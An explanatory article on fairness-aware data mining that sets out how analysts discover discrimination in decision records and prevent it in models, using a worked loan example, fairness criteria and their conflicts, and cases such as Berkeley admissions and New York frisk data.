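# Fairness-aware data mining: discovering discrimination in data and preventing it in models

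## The problem and the basic terms

Fairness-aware data mining is a field of computer science that uses data mining, the automated search for patterns in large collections of records, to study unfair decisions. A typical dataset is a bank's file of past loan decisions. Each row, or decision record, holds what the bank knew about one applicant (income, employment, address, perhaps sex and age) and whether it approved or refused the loan. An analyst can search the file for signs that the bank treated some applicants unfairly. The analyst can also use it to train a model, a program that learns from old decisions how to make new ones, but the model may repeat any unfairness in the old decisions. In this field, discovery means finding discrimination in existing decision records or in the outputs of an existing model, and prevention means building or altering a model so that its outputs meet a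 stated fairness criterion.

The field goes back to *Discrimination-aware data mining* (Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini, 2008). It studied classification rules, which are if-then statements that a program extracts from a database, and showed that such rules can discriminate when a lender uses them to decide on credit. An extended version of that work, *Data Mining for Discrimination Discovery* (Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini, 2010), explained how a model learns old prejudice from data. If employers routinely deny certain jobs to pregnant women, the records will show a strong association between pregnancy and refusal, and a learning algorithm is likely to turn that association into a general rule. The rule may then go unnoticed inside the model. But because data mining detects such patterns, it can also help investigators find discrimination, since they could never check every combination of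 attributes by hand.

The field's early name was "discrimination-aware" data mining. Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2012), in *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer*, gave two reasons for dropping it. The techniques have uses besides avoiding discrimination, such as recommending friends on a social network without regard to their politics. Also, "discrimination" in data mining often means classification, or telling one class of things from another. The change took some years. Indrė Žliobaitė still wrote "discrimination-aware" in a 2015 survey but called a later paper *Fairness-aware machine learning* (2017). Kamishima (2025), in *Fairness-aware Machine Learning*, used the newer term for a survey of methods for both discovering and reducing unfairness.

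### Direct and indirect discrimination

A protected attribute is a characteristic on the basis of which law or ethics forbids unequal treatment. According to the Stanford MS&E 125 course notes *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, US examples include race, color, religion, sex, national origin, age and disability, and the exact list depends on the statute. A protected group consists of people who share a value of such an attribute and may be at a disadvantage because of it.

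Direct discrimination is treating someone worse because of a protected attribute, as when a landlord refuses a tenant because of the tenant's race. Indirect discrimination occurs when a rule that does not mention the protected attribute leads to a worse result for a protected group. *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning* (Žliobaitė, 2015) gives the example of a club that accepts only a driver's license as identification. The rule applies to everyone, but people with severe visual impairments cannot get a license.

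The standard example in lending is redlining. Banks used to refuse loans to residents of selected neighborhoods, and the name comes from the red lines drawn on maps around areas where many members of minorities lived. Race was not a formal criterion, but the address served as a proxy, an attribute that carries information about a protected attribute.

Ruggieri and colleagues use an invented case to show how an analyst could expose redlining in records that have no field for race. In one New York neighborhood, 95% of people fall into the bad credit class, against 25% across the city. Census data show that 80% of the neighborhood's residents are black. Among 100 residents who match these figures, only five are outside the bad credit class. Even if all five were black, 75 of the 80 black residents would still be in it. That is 94%, more than three and a half times the city-wide rate. The calculation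 depends on the census share also holding among the people in the bank's file, which it may not, since loan applicants are rarely a random sample of their neighborhood.

In this example, neighbors of different races may get the same treatment, so redlining passes what Žliobaitė calls the twin test, which requires that two people who differ only in the protected characteristic receive the same decision. The harm appears only when we compare whole groups.

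Whether the harm is also unlawful depends on the place and the year. US lawyers use the term disparate impact, and Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, describes disparate-impact liability as a ban on lending practices that have discriminatory effects and no legitimate business justification. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, had contained an "effects test" of this kind since 1977, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* (2026) by the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, then amended the regulation, effective July 21, 2026. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) explains that the new text removes the effects test and states that the Act does not recognize disparate-impact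 liability. The change faces at least two lawsuits, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* (2026). The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed one of them on October 29, with NCLC among their lawyers. Analysts can still measure indirect discrimination in US loan records, but lenders' liability for it is now in dispute.

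### Two hundred loan applicants

A small table of invented data illustrates the measures. In this example, a bank has decided on 200 applications, half from men and half from women, and has recorded each applicant's sex and income level.

| Income | Sex | Applicants | Approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | Men | 80 | 60 | 75% |
| Higher | Women | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| Lower | Men | 20 | 5 | 25% |
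| Lower | Women | 80 | 20 | 25% |
| All | Men | 100 | 65 | 65% |
| All | Women | 100 | 30 | 30% |

The simplest measure is the risk difference, the rate of a decision in one group minus its rate in the other. Here it is 65% − 30% = 35 percentage points. Žliobaitė, who calls it the mean difference, found it to be the most popular measure in the field's early work. The other common measure is the ratio of the rates. Here it is 30 / 65 = 46%, so women were approved at a little under half the rate of men. According to Žliobaitė, US courts treat a ratio below 80% as discriminatory, and the bank's ratio is far below that.

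Difference and ratio can rank disparities differently. Approval rates of 95% and 60% are 35 points apart and have a ratio of 0.63. Rates of 6% and 3% are only 3 points apart, but their ratio of 0.5 indicates a greater disparity.

Both measures use only sex and the decision. In this table, most of the men have higher incomes and most of the women have lower ones, and a lender can have a good reason to consider income. Some of the 35 points may therefore be an explained difference, the part of a gap that a legitimate attribute accounts for.

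### Why deleting the protected attribute is not enough

Deleting the column for sex before training, which researchers call fairness through unawareness, does not keep a model from discriminating by sex. Other attributes generally encode sex as well, a point that *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models* (2019) takes from earlier work by Barocas and Selbst. In the loan table, guessing "man" for applicants with higher incomes and "woman" for those with lower incomes would be right 160 times out of 200.

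Suppose the bank trains a model on income alone. The model can learn only that the bank approved 70 of 100 higher-income applicants and 25 of 100 lower-income ones. If the model approves new applicants at those rates, and they resemble the old applicants, then 61% of men and 34% of women get loans. Deleting the column has narrowed the gap from 35 points to 27.

A model can also widen the gap. Many classifiers give each person whichever decision was more common among similar people in the past, rather than reproducing past rates. Such a model would approve everyone with a higher income and refuse everyone else. It would therefore approve 80% of men and 20% of women, even though sex is not among its inputs. This 60-point gap is much wider than the one in the bank's own decisions.

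Kamishima and colleagues describe an experiment in which Calders and Verwer trained a classifier on US census records to predict whether a person has a high income. In the records, the share of men with high incomes exceeded the share of women by 0.19. A naive Bayes classifier, a simple model that combines the evidence from each attribute as if the attributes were independent, widened the difference to 0.34 in its predictions. The difference was still 0.28 when sex was deleted from the training data. Kamishima and colleagues attribute the widening mainly to learning algorithms' preference for simple patterns. High-earning women were rare in the data, and algorithms tend to discard rare cases as exceptions. The experiment is old and the classifier crude, so the exact figures should not carry much weight, but proxies can influence any model that uses attributes correlated with sex. Hajian,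 Bonchi and Castillo (2016) make this point about well-trained models in particular in *Algorithmic Bias*.

Deleting the protected attribute has another drawback. Žliobaitė argues that an algorithm trained without it cannot control for discrimination, so its model would be fair only by luck. But a model that uses sex as an input to loan decisions can treat two otherwise identical applicants differently, which is direct discrimination. Žliobaitė proposes letting the algorithm use the attribute during training but withholding it from the finished model. Researchers were still debating this at the time of the survey.

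### Three criteria of fairness

Preventing discrimination requires a fairness criterion for the model to meet. Researchers have proposed many, and three come up very often. In the formulas below, S = 1 means that a person belongs to the protected group, and S = 0 means that the person does not. X stands for the person's non-protected attributes. Ŷ is the model's output, with Ŷ = 1 for a favorable output, here an approval. Y is the true outcome the model tries to predict, with Y = 1 for an applicant who would repay.

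**Statistical parity** means that all groups receive the favorable outcome at the same rate. For two groups, this is written P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | S = 0), where Ŷ = 1 is the favorable outcome and S is the group.

**Equalized odds** requires that P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, S = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, S = 0) for y = 1 and y = 0. The chance of approval must be the same in every group among applicants who would repay (equal true positive rates), and also among applicants who would default (equal false positive rates).

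**Individual fairness** means that people with the same non-protected attributes have the same chance of the favorable outcome, whatever their group: P(Ŷ = 1 | X = x, S = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | X = x, S = 0), for every x.

If we treat the bank's own decisions as a model's outputs, they miss statistical parity by 35 points. If income is the only attribute that matters, they satisfy individual fairness among lower-income applicants, where men and women both have a 25% chance, but violate it among higher-income applicants, where men have a 75% chance and women 50%. The two models trained on income alone satisfy individual fairness completely, because their outputs are the same for men and women with the same income, but they miss statistical parity by 27 and 60 points.

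This table has no column for repayment, so we can't use it to check equalized odds. Real banks find out whether the people they approved repay, but not whether the people they refused would have repaid. Checking statistical parity doesn't require any repayment data. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, see this as why many legal and professional frameworks rely on statistical parity. They point to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, whose assessment framework for discrimination calls for an equivalent check.

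Statistical parity and equalized odds generally conflict when the groups have different base rates, that is, when the true outcome is more common in one group than in the other. The proof takes a few lines. Write p₀ and p₁ for the base rates of the two groups, and suppose equalized odds holds, so that both groups have the same true positive rate TPR and the same false positive rate FPR. The approval rate of group s is then

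qₛ = pₛ · TPR + (1 − pₛ) · FPR.

Statistical parity demands q₀ = q₁. Subtracting one expression from the other turns this demand into

(p₀ − p₁) · (TPR − FPR) = 0.

So either the base rates are equal or TPR equals FPR. If TPR equals FPR, the model is as likely to approve someone who would default as someone who would repay, so it is no more useful to the bank than choosing applicants at random.

Bargh and colleagues use an invented mortgage lender to show how equalized odds and parity can conflict. Among the lender's applicants, 33% of experienced workers and 10% of young workers repay on time. A classifier satisfies equalized odds if, in both groups, it approves 70% of those who repay and 30% of those who do not. It fails parity, however, because it approves about 43% of the experienced workers and 34% of the young ones. Approving 30% of each group regardless of repayment would meet both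 criteria but make the classifier useless.

The result rules out meeting both criteria exactly, but a model can still come fairly close to each, with some loss of accuracy. It also treats the recorded base rates as correct. Whether an applicant repaid a loan is more or less a matter of fact, but in hiring the "true outcome" in the data is often an earlier human decision, so a difference in base rates may itself reflect discrimination. A model can satisfy equalized odds on such labels and still reproduce the old bias, which is why Bargh and colleagues advise caution with the criterion in these cases.

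## Discovery and prevention: two aims and how surveys arrange them

A regulator who suspects a bank of discrimination and an engineer building the bank's next model may start from the same decision records, but they need different results. In the slides for their 2016 tutorial, Hajian and colleagues describe discovery as a procedure with three inputs: a database of past decisions, a set of groups that may have suffered discrimination, and a criterion of unlawful discrimination. The output is the part of the database, and the people in it, for which the criterion holds.

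Hajian and colleagues divide prevention into three steps. The developer defines a fairness constraint, changes the data, algorithm or model to satisfy it, and measures how useful the result still is. The output is a decision-making process that does not discriminate and loses as little quality as possible.

| | Discovery | Prevention |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Decision records or access to a model, groups to examine, a criterion of discrimination | Training data or an existing model, a fairness criterion |
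| Output | Suspect records, people or groups | A model whose outputs meet the criterion |
| Typical user | A regulator, researcher or auditor | The developer of a model |
| Success | The suspect cases stand up to statistical and legal scrutiny | The model meets the criterion on new cases and remains accurate |

Suppose an analyst runs a discovery program on the 200 loan records. The protected group is women, and the criterion is a gap of at least 20 percentage points between the approval rates of men and women with the same income level. The program returns the 20 higher-income women because the bank approved 50% of them and 75% of the higher-income men. It leaves out the lower-income women because the bank approved 25% of both sexes at that level. The bank refused ten of the higher-income women, but would have refused only five at the men's approval rate. This suggests that about five refusals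 were unfair, but the analyst can't tell which ones from the result.

A developer would use the same records to build a model for applicant 201. Whether the model succeeds depends on the fairness criterion. The income-only models described earlier, for example, meet individual fairness but fail statistical parity.

Success is hard to judge in discovery because nobody has marked which of the bank's refusals were discriminatory, so researchers cannot score a program by counting its correct answers. In *Discrimination discovery in scientific project evaluation*, Romei, Ruggieri and Turini (2013) instead used statistical significance to assess possible gender bias in research funding. They used data mining to find contexts of possible discrimination, then regression to test whether each finding was significant. A context is a subset of records that share some non-protected attributes. A significant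 gap can still have a lawful reason. In *A KDD Process for Discrimination Discovery*, Ruggieri and Turini (2016) argue that practitioners and legal scholars will accept such methods only if researchers provide case studies, refine the methods and settle on a standard process.

Prevention is harder to score than it seems. A developer can calculate both a fairness measure and an accuracy rate, but accuracy usually means agreement with past decisions. If a model copies every decision in the loan table except that it approves five more higher-income women, it agrees with the bank in 195 of 200 cases. A model that also copies the discrimination agrees in all 200. Hajian and colleagues list this among the field's open challenges, noting that developers measure usefulness on training data that may itself be biased.

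In *Fairness-aware machine learning*, Žliobaitė calls prevention "orthogonal" to discovery, whereas Hajian and colleagues call the two complementary. Both descriptions are reasonable. A regulator can find discrimination without building a model, and a developer can impose statistical parity without checking whether past decisions were unfair. But prevention can also use the results of discovery.

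### Three maps of the field

The 2016 tutorial divides discovery by technique. It notes whether each technique detects discrimination against groups (as mining for if-then rules does) or against individuals (as comparing each person with similar people does). It divides prevention by whether a developer changes the training data (pre-processing), the learning algorithm (in-processing) or the finished model's outputs (post-processing). It reserves the name "fairness-aware data mining" for prevention, though other researchers use it for the whole field. The scheme makes little use of the type of prediction. Most work up to then had dealt with yes-or-no decisions such as hiring, and the tutorial lists regression and recommendation as future work.

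Kamishima's survey, *Advances in the Technologies of Fairness-aware Data Mining* (2017), also starts from the division between discovery and prevention, which it credits to Ruggieri and colleagues. It then sorts prevention methods both by stage and by the model's task, such as classification, regression or recommendation. Kamishima's tutorial for a Japanese symposium on image sensing, *機械学習と公平性* ("Machine Learning and Fairness", 2023), presents the scheme as a tree. The tree adds a split between discovery from datasets and discovery from models, but still includes tasks only under prevention.

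Zhao and Chen place the tasks differently in *Unfairness Discovery and Prevention For Few-Shot Regression* (2020). They divide the field into discovery and prevention, then say that "it", apparently the whole field, falls into five tasks: classification (predicting a category), regression (predicting a number), clustering (sorting people into groups without preset labels), recommendation, and dimension reduction (compressing many attributes into a few). In *Rank-Based Multi-task Learning For Fair Regression*, also from 2020, they write that prevention divides into these five tasks. A related paper, *Fair Meta-Learning For Few-Shot Classification* (2020), uses the broader wording, immediately followed by a heading about prevention in classification.

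Zhao and Chen's citations suggest that the five tasks divide only prevention, rather than both discovery and prevention. Nearly all the classification and regression papers they cite for the tasks reappear a little later as examples of prevention.

Still, discovery isn't limited to one task. The 2016 slides include a finding that non-black hosts on Airbnb can charge about 12% more than black hosts, and price is a numeric outcome, as in regression. They also include Latanya Sweeney's finding that searches for names common among black Americans were much more likely to bring up ads about arrest records. Choosing which ad to show is close to recommendation. Zhao and Chen's own discovery method deals with crime rates, which they sort into low, medium and high before comparing groups. It seems best to divide both aims by the five tasks, though researchers have done far more on prevention.

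The term "regression" can cause confusion because in prevention it refers to the kind of model the developer wants to make fair, while in discovery it can also refer to the analyst's tool. Zhao and Chen describe a traditional method in which a statistician fits a regression to decision records, includes the protected attribute, and flags discrimination if that attribute's coefficient is significant. An investigator could use this method on yes-or-no loan decisions, even though the task there is classification.

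### Searching records and probing models

Kamishima's tree divides discovery according to what the analyst can do. In discovery from datasets, the analyst searches a fixed set of records for people or subgroups who were treated unfairly. According to Kamishima's 2023 slides, the research problems include searching the many combinations of attribute values efficiently and dealing with attributes that legitimately explain a gap. In discovery from models, the analyst can submit inputs to a model and observe the outputs, often without seeing how the model works. The problems here include choosing the inputs and deciding what to assume about the model.

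The loan file contains only 20 higher-income women, and searching it can't produce more. If the bank used a model, an analyst could send it thousands of invented applications, including pairs that differ only in the applicant's sex. This would give much more evidence about direct discrimination. But invented applicants may be unlike any real ones, and testing the model on them can't show how many actual customers suffered harm or how loan officers made decisions before the model existed.

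A model can be biased even when the recorded decisions look fair. Žliobaitė describes a program that ranks job applicants' CVs and places every candidate of nationality X above every candidate of nationality Y, although both groups are equally qualified. If the employer has time to interview everyone, the recorded invitation rates are identical for both groups. In the next round, with fewer interview slots, the same ranking could shut out all the candidates of nationality Y. An analyst could detect this bias immediately by inspecting the ranking, but not from the first round's invitations alone.

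Researchers worked on models well before Kamishima drew the distinction. In *Integrating induction and deduction for finding evidence of discrimination*, Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2009) combined the two approaches by feeding a pool of inputs to an automatic decision system and mining the resulting decisions for discriminatory rules, as if they were historical records.

Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025), in *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, also work between the two. They start from a dataset of a classifier's decisions and ask what the model would have decided about a person if their protected status had been different, a case that the dataset does not contain.

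### Cases on the boundary

The 2023 slides describe a 2018 audit, led by Joy Buolamwini, of three commercial systems that guess a person's gender from a photograph. Existing test sets consisted largely of lighter-skinned men, so the auditors built one balanced by skin type and gender. The error rates for darker-skinned women were 20.8% for Microsoft's system, 34.7% for IBM's and 34.5% for Face++. No system had an error rate above 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

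This is discovery, because the auditors identified a group that the systems served badly but did not change the systems. IBM then moved to prevention by releasing a version with new training data and a new algorithm, which cut its error rate for darker-skinned women to 3.5%. The same measurement revealed the fault in the old version and checked the repair in the new one, so the calculation alone does not determine whether an audit serves discovery or prevention. When a developer audits a system before release and uses the result to decide whether to retrain it, the audit is the measuring step of prevention.

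A developer can relabel records flagged as discriminatory before training a model. Luong, Ruggieri and Turini did this in *k-NN as an implementation of situation testing for discrimination discovery and prevention* (2011). For each person in a protected group, they found the nearest neighbors inside and outside that group, and labeled the person a victim of discrimination if the two sets of neighbors were treated significantly differently. They then changed the decisions for these people and trained a classifier on the altered records. In a test on census data, according to Hajian and colleagues, discrimination fell substantially and accuracy slightly.

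The method serves discovery first and then prevention. The list of flagged people is a complete discovery result, and a regulator could use it without training a model. Changing the decisions about those people in the data is prevention by pre-processing.

A list of suspect cases that is good enough for discovery may still be a poor basis for prevention. In the loan table, income is the only attribute available for finding similar applicants, so the method treats all ten higher-income women without loans the same. The bank refused about half of the women similar to them but only a quarter of the men, so a threshold of ten percentage points, for example, would flag all ten. That is reasonable if the aim is to find cases worth investigating. But if the developer changes all ten refusals to approvals, the training data will show a 100% approval rate for higher-income women and 75% for higher-income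 men, whereas changing five would make the rates equal. Real records contain more attributes that distinguish applicants, but a developer still needs to check separately how many labels to change.

A measure used to discover discrimination can also help prevent it. Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2009), in *Measuring Discrimination in Socially-Sensitive Decision Records*, used one family of measures to find discrimination in past decisions and in classifiers trained on them, and to correct the classifiers' rules. Zhao and Chen's rank-based method turns an old statistical test of whether one group's values tend to exceed another's into a constraint on the model during training.

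Hajian and colleagues list a 2015 method by Feldman and colleagues under both discovery and prevention. To test for discrimination, the method predicts people's protected attribute from their other attributes and the decisions. If the prediction succeeds, the decisions may carry information about the protected attribute. To prevent discrimination, the method alters the other attributes to remove the potential for disparate impact, while keeping each person's rank within their own group.

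The same measure can serve both aims. Calculating it on existing decisions is discovery, and requiring a new model to satisfy it is prevention. Once a model has been trained to satisfy a measure, a good score on that measure is weak evidence that the model is fair in other respects. Suppose a developer requires equal overall approval rates in the loan example. A model could approve 65 of 100 men as before, keep the ten approvals among higher-income women, and approve 55 of the 80 lower-income women. The overall risk difference would be zero, but higher-income women would still be 25 percentage points behind higher-income men, and lower-income men would now be about 44 points behind lower-income women. A separate search by income level would find both gaps.

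### Other ways to divide the field

Sorting work by aim shows who would use a method and what they would get from it, but it obscures why the unfairness arose. *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning* (Mehrabi, Morstatter and colleagues, 2021) starts from causes and separates bias in the data from bias that comes from the algorithm. In one of its examples, an algorithm meant to be neutral showed ads for science and technology jobs to fewer women than men, because young women are a valuable audience and cost more to reach. An analyst comparing the numbers of men and women who saw the ads would discover the gap but not this cause. Relabeling past records would probably do little to close the gap, because it came from how the algorithm spent its budget.

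Examining causes can also reveal that people are missing from the data. Kamishima's slides describe a bank that trains a model only on approved applicants and then applies it to all applicants. An analyst who searched the training records for unfair refusals would find none, because the records include only approved applicants.

Surveys that sort methods by fairness definition show where the definitions conflict. In Kamishima's tree, two prevention methods can appear next to each other even though no useful model could satisfy both of their criteria. Kamishima (2026) treats such conflicts as central to the subject in *Impossibility between Fairness Criteria in Machine Learning*. One example is the conflict between statistical parity and fairness through unawareness, where the model does not use the protected attribute.

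The loan table makes this conflict easy to work out. Let a model approve a share *h* of higher-income applicants and a share *l* of lower-income ones, without using sex. Since 80% of the men and 20% of the women have higher incomes, the approval rates are 0.8*h* + 0.2*l* for men and 0.2*h* + 0.8*l* for women. The gap is

0.6 · (*h* − *l*).

It disappears only if *h* equals *l*, which means the model ignores income, its only other information. A developer who wants both parity and a model that distinguishes between incomes must therefore use sex somewhere in the process.

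Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026) organize their survey, *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, around a related conflict. If a lender applies one cutoff score to everybody, similar people get similar decisions, but groups with different scores get different approval rates. A separate cutoff for each group can equalize the rates, but two people with the same score may then get different decisions. The same conflict affects discovery, because a single cutoff looks suspicious when an analyst compares groups, and separate cutoffs look suspicious when the analyst compares individuals.

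The division by stage is useful mainly to developers, because each stage requires different access. A company that buys a finished model may be unable to retrain it or see its training data, and would then have to adjust the outputs. Benítez-Peña and colleagues report that a 2024 review by Hort and colleagues sorted 341 studies this way and counted 123 that used pre-processing, 212 in-processing and 56 post-processing. These counts total 391, so some studies must use more than one approach. But this scheme covers only ways of repairing a model, so it leaves out, for example, a search for discrimination in decisions that loan officers made by hand.

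### Whether recent surveys keep the division

Surveys have become less likely to use discovery and prevention as their main headings. *Discrimination-aware data mining*, by Kashid, Kulkarni and Patankar (2017), reviewed discovery methods and then prevention methods. Kamishima's 2025 survey, *Fairness-aware machine learning*, still covers both, but Kamishima's July 2026 talk is arranged by fairness criterion. Benítez-Peña and colleagues arrange their 2026 survey by fairness definition and technique. They summarize eight surveys published between 2021 and 2025 and describe none as divided between discovery and prevention. Several of the eight sort methods by stage, and others concentrate on definitions, measures or a single field such as health. The summaries are only a few lines long, so some of these surveys may well treat detection under another name.

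The two aims remain common in research and software, often under the names "detection" and "mitigation". *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (2025) presents a neural network testing method that supports both. FAccT's *De-biasing Classifiers with Themis-ml* introduces a programming library with both discrimination discovery and fairness-aware methods. The EU's AI Act also refers to both aims. In a passage that Kamishima quotes in the 2026 talk, it requires a record of why using sensitive personal data was strictly necessary "to detect and correct biases".

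Surveys organized around measures and repairs, however, make it easy to overlook the search for unknown cases. Someone has to choose the groups before a fairness measure can be calculated. The risk difference between men and women across the whole loan file is 35 points, but that figure doesn't show that men and women with the same income are treated unequally only among the higher earners.

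## When a measured difference counts as discrimination

The bank in the loan table approved 65% of men and 30% of women. To conclude from this that it discriminated against women, an analyst needs three premises:

1. The bank approved men and women at different rates.
2. A difference remains between men and women who are alike in every attribute the bank may legitimately consider.
3. The comparison leaves out nothing else that was relevant to the decisions.

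If all three hold, sex is the only explanation left, but in practice each can fail. An analyst can also make the opposite mistake of controlling for an attribute that is itself part of the discrimination.

A gap may be due to chance, particularly in a small group. The usual check divides the gap by its standard error, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, and treats a result above 1.96 as significant. The 35-point gap across the whole loan file scores about 5.3, so chance is a very poor explanation. The 25-point gap among higher-income applicants scores 2.05, because that group has only 20 women. If the bank had approved one more of them, the score would have been 1.65, which is not significant. Žliobaitė warns that a significant gap may still be too small to matter, and that a gap that isn't significant doesn't prove fair treatment, since the sample may be too small.

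The problem grows when analysts divide people by several protected attributes at once. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that comparing every group's gap with one fixed limit raises false alarms in small groups and misses real gaps in large ones. Ferrara instead proposes using the kind of test described above for large groups and Bayesian estimates for small ones, and identifying groups that are too small to support any conclusion.

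### Splitting the gap

Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Handling Conditional Discrimination*, divide the gap between two groups into a part that a legitimate attribute explains and a remainder, which they call bad discrimination:

D_all = P(+ | m) − P(+ | f)

D_expl = Σᵢ [P(eᵢ | m) − P(eᵢ | f)] · P\*(+ | eᵢ)

D_bad = D_all − D_expl

Here + is approval, m and f are men and women, and eᵢ is one level of the legitimate attribute. P\*(+ | eᵢ) is the approval rate that people at that level would have had if the bank had ignored sex. Nobody observes this rate, so Žliobaitė and colleagues estimate it as the simple average of the men's and women's rates.

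In the loan table, the estimate is (75% + 50%) / 2 = 62.5% for higher incomes and 25% for lower ones. Since 80% of the men and 20% of the women have higher incomes, the explained difference is

(0.8 − 0.2) · 62.5 + (0.2 − 0.8) · 25 = 22.5 points.

The other 12.5 of the 35 points are unexplained.

The unexplained difference of 12.5 points depends on how we estimate the fair approval rate for higher-income applicants. If the fair rate was the men's 75%, the unexplained difference is 5 points, because the bank should have approved five more women. If it was the women's 50%, the difference is 20 points, because the bank should have refused 20 more men. Pooling all 100 higher-income applicants gives a rate of 70% and leaves 8 points unexplained.

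Žliobaitė and colleagues justify the simple average with a model of how biased people decide. In their model, the decision maker scores each applicant on merit, adds a fixed bonus for men, subtracts the same amount for women, and accepts everyone above a cutoff. The bonus raises men's acceptance rate by roughly as much as the penalty lowers women's, so the fair rate is about halfway between the two.

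Žliobaitė and colleagues reject pooled rates because these carry the bias over to the legitimate attribute. In their invented university, medicine accepts 15% of women and 25% of men, and 80% of its applicants are women. Pooling gives medicine a rate of 17%, while averaging the two rates gives 20%, so a model built to match the pooled rate would penalize everyone who applied to medicine. Averaging also has a drawback, since it changes the total number of acceptances. In the loan table, approvals would fall from 95 to about 88. They consider that acceptable for loans, where a bank can approve anyone who qualifies, but less suitable for scholarships, where the number of places is fixed.

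The loan table doesn't fit their model especially well. It shows no gap at the lower income level, but a fixed penalty for women should lower women's approval rate at both levels unless hardly any lower-income applicants were near the cutoff. So 12.5 points is a reasonable estimate within a range of 5 to 20.

### Whether income may count as an explanation

The calculation works with any attribute, even an unsuitable one. In US census data, Žliobaitė and colleagues found that "relationship" accounted for much of the income gap between men and women. But its values include "husband" and "wife", so it largely restates a person's sex. Working hours are a more plausible explanation, as the women worked an average of 36.4 hours a week and the men 42.4. Žliobaitė and colleagues leave the choice of attribute to the law or to experts in the field. A practical reason for this, given in *Machine learning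 fairness notions* (2020), is that a decision maker who chooses the legitimate attributes can manipulate the test.

The incomes in the table may themselves reflect discrimination, even though income seems a legitimate factor for a lender to consider. Suppose employers underpay women, and with fair pay 50 of the 100 women would be in the higher-income group instead of 20. With the same fair approval rates, legitimate differences in income explain only (0.8 − 0.5) · (62.5 − 25) = 11.25 points, and the remainder rises to 23.75. If fair pay would have put 80 women in the higher-income group, as many as the men, legitimate differences in income explain none of the gap, and all 35 points count as discrimination.

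But the bank didn't set anyone's wages, so a regulator who wants to know whether loan officers treated women worse should use the 12.5 figure. Someone studying how discrimination limits women's access to credit should also count the effect of unfair pay. Žliobaitė and colleagues' method suits the regulator's purpose, because they assume that all the bad discrimination in the historical records is direct.

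### Berkeley admissions

A gap can also change direction when the analyst holds an attribute fixed. For fall 1973, 8,442 men and 4,321 women applied to graduate school at the University of California, Berkeley, which admitted 44% of the men and 35% of the women, as DePaul University's *Gender Bias in Berkeley Grad School Admissions* sets out. The University of Pennsylvania's *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?* gives these figures for the six largest departments:

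| Department | Men's admission rate | Women's admission rate | Male applicants | Female applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 82% | 825 | 108 |
| B | 63% | 68% | 560 | 25 |
| C | 37% | 34% | 325 | 593 |
| D | 33% | 35% | 417 | 375 |
| E | 28% | 24% | 191 | 393 |
| F | 6% | 7% | 373 | 341 |
| All six | 45% | 30% | 2,691 | 1,835 |

Women had higher admission rates than men in four of the six departments and slightly lower rates in the other two, yet their overall rate was 15 points lower. Departments A and B, which admitted most of their applicants, received about half of the men's applications and only 7% of the women's. When the University of Pennsylvania weights each department's rates by its total number of applicants, using the same weights for both sexes, the overall rates become 39% for men and 43% for women. The formula for the explained difference gives a similar result. Choice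 of department explains nearly 18 points, more than the whole gap, which leaves women three or four points ahead.

Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. The Berkeley table is good evidence that departments did not, on the whole, admit women at lower rates than the men who applied to the same department. Žliobaitė and colleagues take the case to show that there was no discrimination, but the table doesn't establish that. It doesn't include applicants' qualifications. The 108 women who applied to department A may have been unusually strong, in which case even an 82% admission rate could have been too low. And if Berkeley had funded fewer places in the fields women tended to choose, department would raise the same difficulty as income does in the loan example.

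### Leaving out too much and holding too much fixed

Omitted-variable bias arises when an analysis leaves out a relevant attribute that decision makers used. Suppose that, among the higher-income applicants, 60 of the 80 men and 10 of the 20 women had clean payment histories, and that the bank approved everyone with a clean history and refused everyone else. This would produce the rates in the table, even though the bank treated men and women with the same history alike.

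An omitted attribute can also hide discrimination. The bank approved 25% of lower-income men and 25% of lower-income women. If 5 of the 20 men and 40 of the 80 women had clean histories, the bank could have approved all 5 of those men but only half of those 40 women, and the overall approval rates would still be equal.

Holding every recorded attribute fixed can also hide discrimination. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, illustrate this with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), in which the US Supreme Court considered an employer that required a high school diploma for promotion. The rule excluded many black employees and had little to do with how well people did the job. An analyst who compared only black and white employees with the same education would probably find a smaller gap, because the comparison removes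 the effect of the disputed rule. The legal scholar Ian Ayres calls this included-variable bias. Similarly, discrimination through redlining disappears from the results when an analyst compares only applicants from the same neighborhood.

Jung and colleagues propose using the outcome to determine how much each attribute should count. They applied this method to 2.2 million pedestrian stops by New York police between 2008 and 2011. Officers frisked 44% of the white people they stopped, 57% of the black people and 58% of the Hispanic people, so the odds of being frisked were about 1.7 times as high for the two minorities as for white people. In a standard regression that controlled for everything officers had recorded before the frisk, this ratio fell to about 1.2.

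Jung and colleagues instead used the recorded attributes to estimate each person's chance of carrying a weapon, then compared frisk rates for people of different races with the same estimated chance. The racial gaps were substantially larger than in the standard regression. With this method, an attribute such as location can justify a frisk only as far as it predicts weapons. In the loan example, a neighborhood would count only as far as it predicts repayment.

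The standard regression suits a claim that officers treated people differently because of race. The risk-based comparison is better for a claim that their practices harmed some groups without justification. Jung and colleagues created artificial data in which race had no direct influence on the decision to frisk. The regression correctly found almost no gap between people with the same recorded attributes, but it missed large gaps between people who were equally likely to carry a weapon.

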